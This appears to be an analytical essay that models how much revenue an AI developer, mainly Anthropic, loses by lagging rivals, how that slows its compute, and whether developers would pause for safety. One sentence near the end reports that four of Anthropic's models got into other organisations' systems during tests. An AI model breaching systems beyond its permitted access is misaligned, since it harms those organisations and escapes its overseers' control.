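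Revenue has not clearly become less concentrated over time. Anthropic has taken at least 61% of spending on Vercel every month since December 2025. The combined share of the four largest American developers fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, mostly because Google lost share. But among AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their combined share of revenue to 89%, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.

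Consumer use has become less concentrated on one seller. By June 2026, when OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index, ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% (Nolan, 2026).

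## How much revenue does a lag of several months cost?

Every estimate of the revenue lost by falling months behind is indirect. One starts from how much revenue comes from new models, another from how fast spending has moved between two rivals, and another from how much paid work needs a top model. All of them rely heavily on evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

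### Revenue from new models

Over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the six months to September 30, 2026, according to the prospectus figure that OnlyCFO quotes. That is at least $13.6 billion from the new versions and at most $3.4 billion from older ones. If Anthropic had released nothing after March, and everyone who paid for a newer version had gone to a rival instead, it would have lost at least 80% of its revenue for the quarter.

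That figure applies to a lag of roughly six months. Opus 4.6, released on February 5, would still have been Anthropic's best model in the third quarter, when it was five to eight months old.

The true penalty would have been lower because many customers switch to a new Claude version from an older one, as Fradkin found with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without an upgrade, some of those customers would have left, but others would have kept using the older model. If Anthropic had moved every customer to a new version overnight, new versions would have accounted for 100% of revenue, even if nobody had noticed an improvement.

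Let *r* be the part of the new versions' revenue that would have stayed with Anthropic's older models, and *c* the extra price cut needed to keep selling those models. Then

lag penalty = 1 − (0.2 + 0.8 × *r*) × (1 − *c*)

| Part of new-version revenue that stays (*r*) | Penalty with no extra price cut | Penalty with a 20% extra price cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% |
| A quarter | 60% | 68% |
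| Half | 40% | 52% |
| 70% | 24% | 39% |
| 90% | 8% | 26% |

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gives some idea of *r*. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel fell by about 4 points during the suspension, and Fable 5 took 13 points once it returned, so about 70% of that money seems to have stayed with Anthropic. But the suspension lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8, was new. Customers would have had more reason to leave if that model had been six months old, so 70% is probably too high for a lag of that length. If *r* had been between 50% and 70%, the penalty would have been between 24% and 52%, depending on the price cut. The 50% figure is a judgement.

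Anthropic's growth suggests that the penalty could be larger. The company's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before any of the new versions came out. If revenue had stayed at that level, the penalty would have been 72% by the third quarter, even with no lost sales. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, as customers found more uses for the models they already had, but the published figures do not show how much.

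### The shift from Anthropic to OpenAI

The companies that OpenRouter examined spent three times as much on Anthropic as on OpenAI in January 2026, and about the same on each in September. If Anthropic had kept three-quarters of the two developers' combined sales to these companies, it would have earned 50% more from them in September. By that comparison, its penalty was a third of the revenue it would have earned.

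The logit formula, which *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) counts among economists' workhorse models of market shares, converts this shift into a change in appeal. In the formula, the logarithm of one seller's sales divided by the other's equals the difference in their appeal:

ln(3 ÷ 1) − ln(1 ÷ 1) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Anthropic's appeal relative to OpenAI's fell by an average of about 0.14 a month over eight months. This figure doesn't depend on growth in total spending, which multiplies both sellers' sales by the same factor.

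This estimate measures the loss per month of calendar time, whereas the lag penalty depends on the loss per month of lag. The two are the same only if Anthropic's position against OpenAI worsened by a month every month. If it worsened by four months in total, for example from two months ahead in coding agents to two months behind, the loss per month of lag was 0.27. Price cuts, outages and Anthropic's data-retention policy also contributed to the shift, and if they explain half of it, the loss per month of lag is half as large. The table shows what each reading implies for a seller that would otherwise have had half of a two-seller market.

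| Reading of the OpenRouter shift | Appeal lost per month of lag | Penalty at 3 months | Penalty at 6 months | Penalty at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag explains half, and Anthropic slipped by eight months | 0.07 | 10% | 20% | 39% |
| Lag explains all, and Anthropic slipped by eight months | 0.14 | 20% | 39% | 68% |
| Lag explains all, and Anthropic slipped by four months | 0.27 | 39% | 68% | 93% |

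Nobody has measured how far Anthropic slipped. OpenAI was ahead on Epoch AI's index in both January and June, which would mean that lag explains very little. But most of these customers were buying help with programming, so the index may not reflect the lag that mattered to them.

The penalty also depends on the seller's starting share. At 0.14 a month, a six-month lag costs a seller 24% of its revenue if it starts with three-quarters of the market and 49% if it starts with one-quarter. Small sellers lose a larger fraction because almost all their customers who reconsider choose another seller, while many of a dominant seller's customers would choose it again.

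Other samples moved at different speeds. The ratio of Ramp customers paying Anthropic to those paying OpenAI rose only from 1.07 in April to 1.10 in October. New buyers moved much faster than OpenRouter's companies, in the opposite direction. According to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), which used Ramp's data, companies buying AI for the first time split their spending 60 to 40 in OpenAI's favour in early December 2025, and by mid-March Anthropic was getting over 73% of it. If OpenAI received the rest, the natural log of Anthropic's share divided by OpenAI's rose by 1.4 in about three and a half months, or 0.4 a month. New buyers have no old prompts to rewrite, so this is probably close to what happens without switching costs.

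Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter despite the shift. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its run-rate revenue grew more than 70% over the same three months and that the business portion doubled. If Anthropic's revenue had also grown 70%, it would have been $19.7 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so the shortfall was 14%.

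That comparison probably makes Anthropic look better than it was, because it compares Anthropic's booked revenue for a whole quarter with the change in OpenAI's run-rate from the start of the quarter to the end. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the second quarter, so by the end of June they were already well above that quarter's average, and its run-rate probably grew by less than 47% over the next quarter. If it grew by 30%, which is a guess, Anthropic fell 24% short of OpenAI's overall growth, a loss of 0.09 a month. Against OpenAI's business sales alone, the shortfall was 35%, or 0.14 a month, which matches the OpenRouter figure.

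Some of the loss seems to have happened quickly. Anthropic's token sales on Ramp fell 13% in September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also cut several prices that month, so not all of the drop came from customers using Claude less. In October, after Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic's total run-rate revenue jumped but its sales on Ramp barely grew, so it isn't clear whether the customers who shifted spending to OpenAI came back.

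### Spending on work that needs a top model

Older models can do much of the work that customers pay for. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the investor Tunguz matched OpenRouter's most-used models with their scores on Artificial Analysis's index. About 84% of the tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best model on OpenRouter's list that week. In August, six models handled 80% of the tokens at an average of $0.50 per million, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

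Models near the top sell a minority of tokens but take in most of the revenue, because they charge more per token. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens, 16 million of them from models near the top at $20 per million and 84 million from other models at $0.50 per million. They spend $320 on the first group and $42 on the second, so 88% of their money goes to models near the top. That share falls to 79% if those models cost $10 per million on average, which is about what Opus 5 cost, and to 66% if they cost $5.

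These percentages are rough. The 84% covers November 2025 to May 2026, the $0.50 is from August, and some older models in the second group are expensive. Tunguz also points out that OpenRouter misses customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counting them would make the frontier's share larger.

Ramp's figures are already in dollars. According to Kharazian, the developers' most expensive lines (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5% of spending by Ramp's customers in October, up from 67.7% in September. So a developer whose most expensive line was not competitive would have about 70% of its revenue at risk if its customers spent like Ramp's.

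A developer that lacks only the newest flagship risks much less revenue. Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of businesses' spending on Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Ramp concluded that Fable 5, at twice the price of Sol, had reached an upper limit on what businesses would pay for more performance.

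To turn the 70% at risk into a penalty, one has to assume how much of it would leave. On Vercel, Fable 5.1 took about a third of the combined spending on it and the equally priced Astra. If equally good models would have shared the money equally, the less popular one lost a third of its sales. After six months the gap would be wider, so suppose that between one-third and two-thirds of top-model spending leaves, along with a tenth of the rest:

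low estimate = 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 26%

high estimate = 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 50%

The two-thirds and one-tenth figures are judgements. The resulting estimate overlaps with the 24 to 52% estimated from the age of models and the 20 to 68% estimated from the OpenRouter shift.

### Estimates by type of customer

Each range below is for a developer that trails by the stated number of months at the work that row's customers pay for. Estimates are calculated from published figures, and judgements are informed guesses. The first row covers only start-ups and technology companies, because large firms' coding is in the third row.

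| Revenue from | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 20–40% (estimate) | 40–70% (estimate) | 70–95% (judgement) |
| Routine API work | 0–10% (judgement) | 5–25% (judgement) | 15–50% (judgement) |
| Large firms | 5–10% (estimate) | 20–30% (estimate) | 50–65% (judgement) |
| Consumers | 0–5% (judgement) | 0–15% (judgement) | 10–40% (judgement) |

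The 12-month figures are all judgements because no developer with large sales has been a year behind in this market since businesses began spending heavily on it.

**Coding agents.** These ranges use losses of 0.14 to 0.27 a month from the OpenRouter shift. They exclude the version in which lag explains only half the shift, because programmers give models long, difficult tasks, where small differences in quality add up. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* attributes Google's small share of AI spending largely to its models trailing at coding and agent work, although they are strong at interpreting images.

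The penalty would be lower than this if prices and outages caused most of the swing towards OpenAI, or if rival models became hard to tell apart. The blog essay *Anthropic Has No Moat* puts rivals about two points behind Claude on a coding benchmark. Faster growth would raise the penalty, because more of the spending would come from new buyers, who moved at 0.4 a month. At that rate, a three-month lag costs more than half of the new business. Customers may also be slow to come back. A summary of *State of AI* reports that users switch models when a new capability changes what they can do, and don't switch back.

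**Routine API work** includes sorting documents, answering simple support questions and extracting data. Chinese models have gained a large share of this work despite trailing American ones by more than half a year. A developer that falls behind in capability therefore loses little of this revenue if its cheap models stay cheap. It would have had to cut its prices for routine work even if it had kept up, so the lag mostly reduces its profit, because its older models cost more to run.

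Cheaper rivals could greatly raise the penalty for falling behind, as they seem to have done for Google in July 2026. The penalty could be close to zero if routine and difficult work remain separate markets. Ramp's *Why low-cost AI models haven't slowed down American AI companies* found that businesses using more open-weight models were still increasing their spending on closed American ones. The amount of routine work is also growing. Between June and October, customer support rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Kharazian expects it to use faster, cheaper models.

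PitchBook argued in June 2026 that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to twelve months but that switching costs last longer, because Claude Code is built into large firms' software pipelines and compliance procedures. *Anthropic Has No Moat* argues instead that a customer can switch models in an afternoon, because its software, instructions and data stay on its own computers.

PitchBook's argument covers only work that a firm has already set up, but much of the spending is on new work. If a firm's spending grows 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter, about 12% of each month's spending is new. The ranges for large firms therefore assume that firms choose a supplier afresh for 10 to 20% of their spending each month. They also assume that the laggard loses 0.14 of appeal per month of lag, and that the gap opens at once and lasts as many months as the lag. If a seller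 with half the market fell six months behind, six months later it would have 41% of the market if firms reconsidered a tenth of their spending each month (a penalty of 18%), or 36% if they reconsidered a fifth (a penalty of 29%). The 0.14 comes mostly from start-ups, and large firms may care less about quality.

Firms that buy more of a developer's products would probably switch less when it falls behind. More than half of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Long contracts would also reduce the lost revenue, but in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, businesses that had seen the deals on offer said customers had the stronger bargaining position.

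Large firms still spend little on AI outside coding. Claude Enterprise users who don't code cost their employers under $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The 1% of Ramp's customers that spend most on AI pay a median of $10,200 per employee a month. A firm has little reason to reopen a contract when it spends so little per user, so the revenue penalty for falling behind would be at the low end for office staff and at the high end for programmers.

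**Consumers.** Free users bring in little revenue whichever model they get. Subscribers pay the same whichever model answers, and for everyday questions many would not notice a six-month gap. Market share has also tracked model quality poorly in the past, since ChatGPT lost share while OpenAI had the highest-scoring model. A lag would cost much more if a rival released something that ordinary people could see was better, such as an assistant that reliably handles their bookings and paperwork.

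The share of revenue a developer loses depends on how much it earns from each group. At a rough guess, Anthropic earns 45% of its revenue from coding agents at start-ups and technology companies, 20% from routine API work, 25% from large firms and 10% from consumers. By the ranges in the table, a developer with that mix would lose 10 to 23% of its revenue at three months behind, 24 to 46% at six and 48 to 73% at twelve. A developer with half its revenue from consumers, 20% each from coding agents and large firms, and 10% from routine work would lose 13 to 30% at six months.

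## How far does lost revenue slow the next model?

How much lost sales delay a developer's next model depends on what other funding the developer has for computing power and how much computing power it has already committed to buy.

### What pays for computing power

Sales now pay for most of Anthropic's costs. The company has raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still had $131 billion of it on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it has used only about $10 billion. OpenAI relied on outside money far more in 2025, when its revenue covered about 38% of its costs.

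Investors are the second source. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). By Understanding AI's count, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public and, separately, to a group of business partners. It expected to receive $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees, according to Asianet Newsable. Added to the June figure, that makes about $237 billion, not counting anything Anthropic earned or spent in between.

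Falling behind makes it harder for a developer to attract new investment, because investors pay for expected sales. The investment bank William Blair put Anthropic's offer price at nine times its estimated 2027 sales. If that multiple held and a lag cut expected sales by 30%, the company's value would also fall by 30%, and it would have to sell 43% more shares to raise the same sum. The multiple would probably fall too, since it reflects hopes of growth.

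Suppliers also finance AI developers. The partners that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares include Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer, and all four supply chips or computing power. Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic for about $161 billion over five years, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay for it upfront. Suppliers that own shares in a struggling developer have a reason to give it easier terms. But Google and Microsoft also sell competing models, so they would lose less than an ordinary lender if the developer's customers switched to those models.

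### Bills that don't shrink with sales

By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Observer reports that payments continue until 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue at the end of September 2026, which would cover less than a fifth of that $70.7 billion even if customers paid all of it in time.

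Most customers can cut their spending at once, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power even if it doesn't use it. Reuters reported in September, citing an earlier draft of the prospectus, that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over ten years. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

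The table shows the contracts behind Tom's Hardware's estimate that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Each yearly figure is the contract's total cost divided by the years in its term, except SpaceX's, which is twelve times the full monthly rate.

| Supplier | Total | Cost per year | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
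| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | $32 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Google's total has since risen to about $121 billion, according to Rijo. The SpaceX contract is more than a third of the yearly cost, so Anthropic could cut its bill substantially within months. But SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice, and it owns a competing developer, xAI.

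Anthropic could cut some of the computing power it already uses if sales fell. It spent about $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, and $5.0 billion of that was under short-term commitments, which it could let lapse first.

By a rough budget, Anthropic's $237 billion in savings could cover a year's shortfall even if a lag cost it 90% of its revenue. Suppose its revenue stays at October's run-rate of $81 billion for a year, and it pays the $70.7 billion due and about $23 billion in other costs, which is the third-quarter rate without compute or the non-cash donation charge. It would then be about $13 billion short. Losing 30% of its revenue would increase the shortfall to about $37 billion, and losing 90% would increase it to about $85 billion.

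Later years are harder because more of the contracts come due. If the five deals cost $103 billion a year and revenue stayed 30% below October's rate, the yearly shortfall would be about $69 billion, and the remaining savings would last just under three years. Cancelling the SpaceX contract would make the savings last about six years but leave Anthropic with less computing power.

Morningstar's analysts likewise think that Anthropic's cash and the money from its listing can cover its near-term bills even if sales stop growing. They add that falling revenue "would be quite difficult for the company to manage", according to Asianet Newsable. The budget suggests that the difficulty would come after the first year. It leaves out the additional computing power that Anthropic would have to order to keep up with its rivals. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds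 of billions of dollars to recoup what it has already committed to spend.

### How long would the next model be delayed?

A fall in sales therefore doesn't immediately take chips away from a developer with savings and long contracts. It reduces what the developer can spend on its next round of computing power, and the resulting delay can be estimated in two steps:

cut in compute = share of revenue lost × share of compute that revenue pays for

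delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − cut)) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the factor by which training compute grows each year. The delay is the time compute takes to grow back to where it would have been.

Suppose a developer loses 30% of its revenue, revenue pays for half its compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year. Its compute falls by 15%, so it has to grow by about 18% to make up the loss. At fivefold a year, compute grows by about 14% a month, so the delay is about 1.2 months. If the developer loses 90% of its revenue and has no other funding, compute has to grow tenfold, which takes about 17 months.

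Tom's Hardware's estimates support the assumption of fivefold growth. They put Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use at at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion a year later. But they cover one company in an exceptional year, and spending is only a rough guide to the amount of computation. Growth may also be slowing. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is only 1.8 times the annual rate of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, although the company will probably buy more than it has committed to.

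| Revenue lost | Share of compute paid from revenue | Cut in compute | Delay if compute grows 5× a year | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | half | 15% | 1.2 months | 1.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 30% | all | 30% | 2.7 months | 3.9 months | 6.2 months |
| 50% | half | 25% | 2.1 months | 3.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 50% | all | 50% | 5.2 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
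| 90% | all | 90% | 17 months | 25 months | 40 months |

Slower growth makes the delay longer, because the developer needs more time to make up the same cut. The share of compute that revenue pays for matters about as much. Anthropic's sales covered nearly all its costs in 2026, but its savings could replace much of the revenue it lost, so half is a reasonable middle case for that share at a company in its position. A developer that replaced every lost dollar from savings would have no delay until the savings ran out.

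The formula also assumes that a cut falls equally on training and on serving customers. Serving took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic lost 30% of its revenue because customers left, it could move the chips that had served them to training, and the 1.2-month delay would shrink to about 0.7 months. If it lost the same revenue by cutting prices but kept every customer, it would still need all its serving chips. The whole cut would then come out of training, and the delay would grow to about 1.7 months.

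Better algorithms shorten the delay if developers keep finding them at the same rate. If these algorithms triple what a unit of compute achieves each year, on top of the fivefold growth, the 15% cut delays the next model by about 0.7 months instead of 1.2. But developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, so a developer short of money might improve its algorithms more slowly.

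Rivals' gains have the opposite effect. For example, two equal developers might each have 100 units of revenue and pay for half their compute out of it. If one loses 30 units to the other, its compute falls to 85% of what it would have been, while its rival's rises to 115%. The gap between them then equals 2.3 months of compute growth, nearly twice the delay that the formula gives for the first developer alone. The rival might instead use its extra revenue to cut prices, which would make the compute gap smaller but take more sales from the first developer.

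### A single delay or slower progress

A one-time loss of revenue sets a developer's compute back by some number of months, and that lag stays the same if its compute then grows as fast as its rivals'. But if lower revenue also slows growth, the lag gets longer every year. If the rivals' compute grows fivefold a year and the developer's only fourfold, the developer falls another 1.7 months behind each year, or about five months over three years. At threefold growth, it would fall nearly four months further behind each year.

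A lasting lag can also grow, because lost revenue leaves less money for compute. On the estimates in the previous section, a developer with Anthropic's mix of customers loses about 35% of its revenue when it is six months behind, taking the middle of the range. If revenue pays for half its compute and compute grows fivefold a year, the developer has 17.5% less compute, and its next model comes another 1.4 months late. At 7.4 months behind, it loses about 41% of its revenue, which delays it slightly more, and the lag settles at about 7.8 months. If compute grows threefold a year instead, the lag settles at about nine months.

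If a developer pays for all its compute from revenue, the first round adds 3.2 months to its lag, each further round adds more, and the lag passes a year without levelling off. A developer without savings could therefore permanently lose its place among the leaders after a six-month delay, while one with savings would end up only a couple of months further behind.

These calculations assume each developer must discover everything itself, but followers can copy the leaders. With fivefold annual growth, the formula would put a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute 14.5 months behind. DeepSeek seems to have used about that fraction for V4 Pro, which matched GPT-5 after eight and a half months. Copying and better methods together seem to have saved DeepSeek about six months.

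The table's longest delays are therefore probably overestimates for a developer whose rivals sell their best models openly. DeepSeek earned very little compared with the American leaders but was about ten months behind them in June 2026. A former leader that had lost 90% of its revenue would probably still have more money and more experienced staff than DeepSeek, so a lag of 17 months would be surprising.

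Imitation also reduces the setback from a pause, because a developer that stops for six months can skip some of its rivals' failed experiments when it resumes. However, it would not regain the lead by copying alone.

### Will developers hold back alone?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows down alone loses customers to the others, so they all keep going. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, argued that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

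Anthropic describes the same pressure in its prospectus, acknowledging that it needs to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, according to The Indian Express. It also warns investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company nevertheless put off the first stage of training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model.

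If that makes the model a month late, the previous section's estimates suggest a loss of roughly 3 to 8% of revenue for as long as the lag lasts, or about $3 billion to $6 billion a year at October's run-rate. Sales figures can't confirm this yet, because the lag would begin only once the model was due to go on sale. The delay is also weak evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue for the public's safety, since the company would have lost its lead if the model had been stolen. Its decision to pause some higher-risk training, after four of its models got into other organisations' systems during tests, is better evidence, but the cost of that pause is unknown.

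Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *What's Happening Now*, an unsigned web summary and so a weak source, adds that the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

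A developer will rarely meet that condition while leads last only about two months. Under the new rule, Anthropic is therefore unlikely to pause on its own unless leads get longer.

In a June 2026 statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

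Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for developers to slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for others, but not to slowing down alone. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

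Letting evaluators in is probably the easiest of these measures for a developer to adopt alone, because it does not by itself delay a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Government support therefore looked distant.

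*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei proposed laws that would limit the pace of development and prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot check how much it gave up, because nobody publishes what a delayed release would have earned.

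### Do these statements serve the company?

A slowdown that applied to every developer could benefit a company that already has large sales. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it "pretty convenient" for Anthropic if its competitors paused while billions of dollars kept coming in. Anthropic's accounts support the argument. Research cost about 60% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so even a modest joint cut in research spending would have turned its operating loss into a profit. It would still owe for its computing power, but it could use some of the chips to serve customers it was turning away.

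Critics also suspect that the warnings are good for business. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that, to sceptics, they can look like a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic continues to race towards it. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay is marketing for the listing, but he takes the essay at face value.

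The marketing explanation is weaker than the one about a joint pause. Anthropic told investors that its technology could be catastrophic and that safety work could delay its revenue, and companies do not usually expect such warnings to raise their share price. But the warnings do protect a company from lawsuits, so including them in a prospectus proves little about what Anthropic would do. A joint slowdown would also have drawbacks for Anthropic, because developers outside it would catch up, and open-weight developers, which were only about seven months behind in June, would soon put pressure on its prices.

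An argument can benefit a company and still be correct, so the better test is whether holding back alone would cost as much as the argument implies. By the previous section's estimates, being six months behind would cost Anthropic 24 to 46% of its revenue, or $19 billion to $37 billion a year at October's run-rate. Its savings are at least six times that, so it could afford to fall six months behind once, although it might struggle if the lag kept growing.

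Lack of money is thus a poor reason for Anthropic to refuse a short pause. It has a stronger reason if pausing alone would do little for safety while its rivals carried on, which is Amodei's main argument for coordination. Revenue figures are not enough to determine whether that is true. A developer with smaller savings, or one that relied on selling new shares every year, would have a better case that it could not afford to stop.

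Anthropic also has more legal freedom to hold back than most listed companies. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders who disliked a pause could not outvote them. Those shareholders could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.
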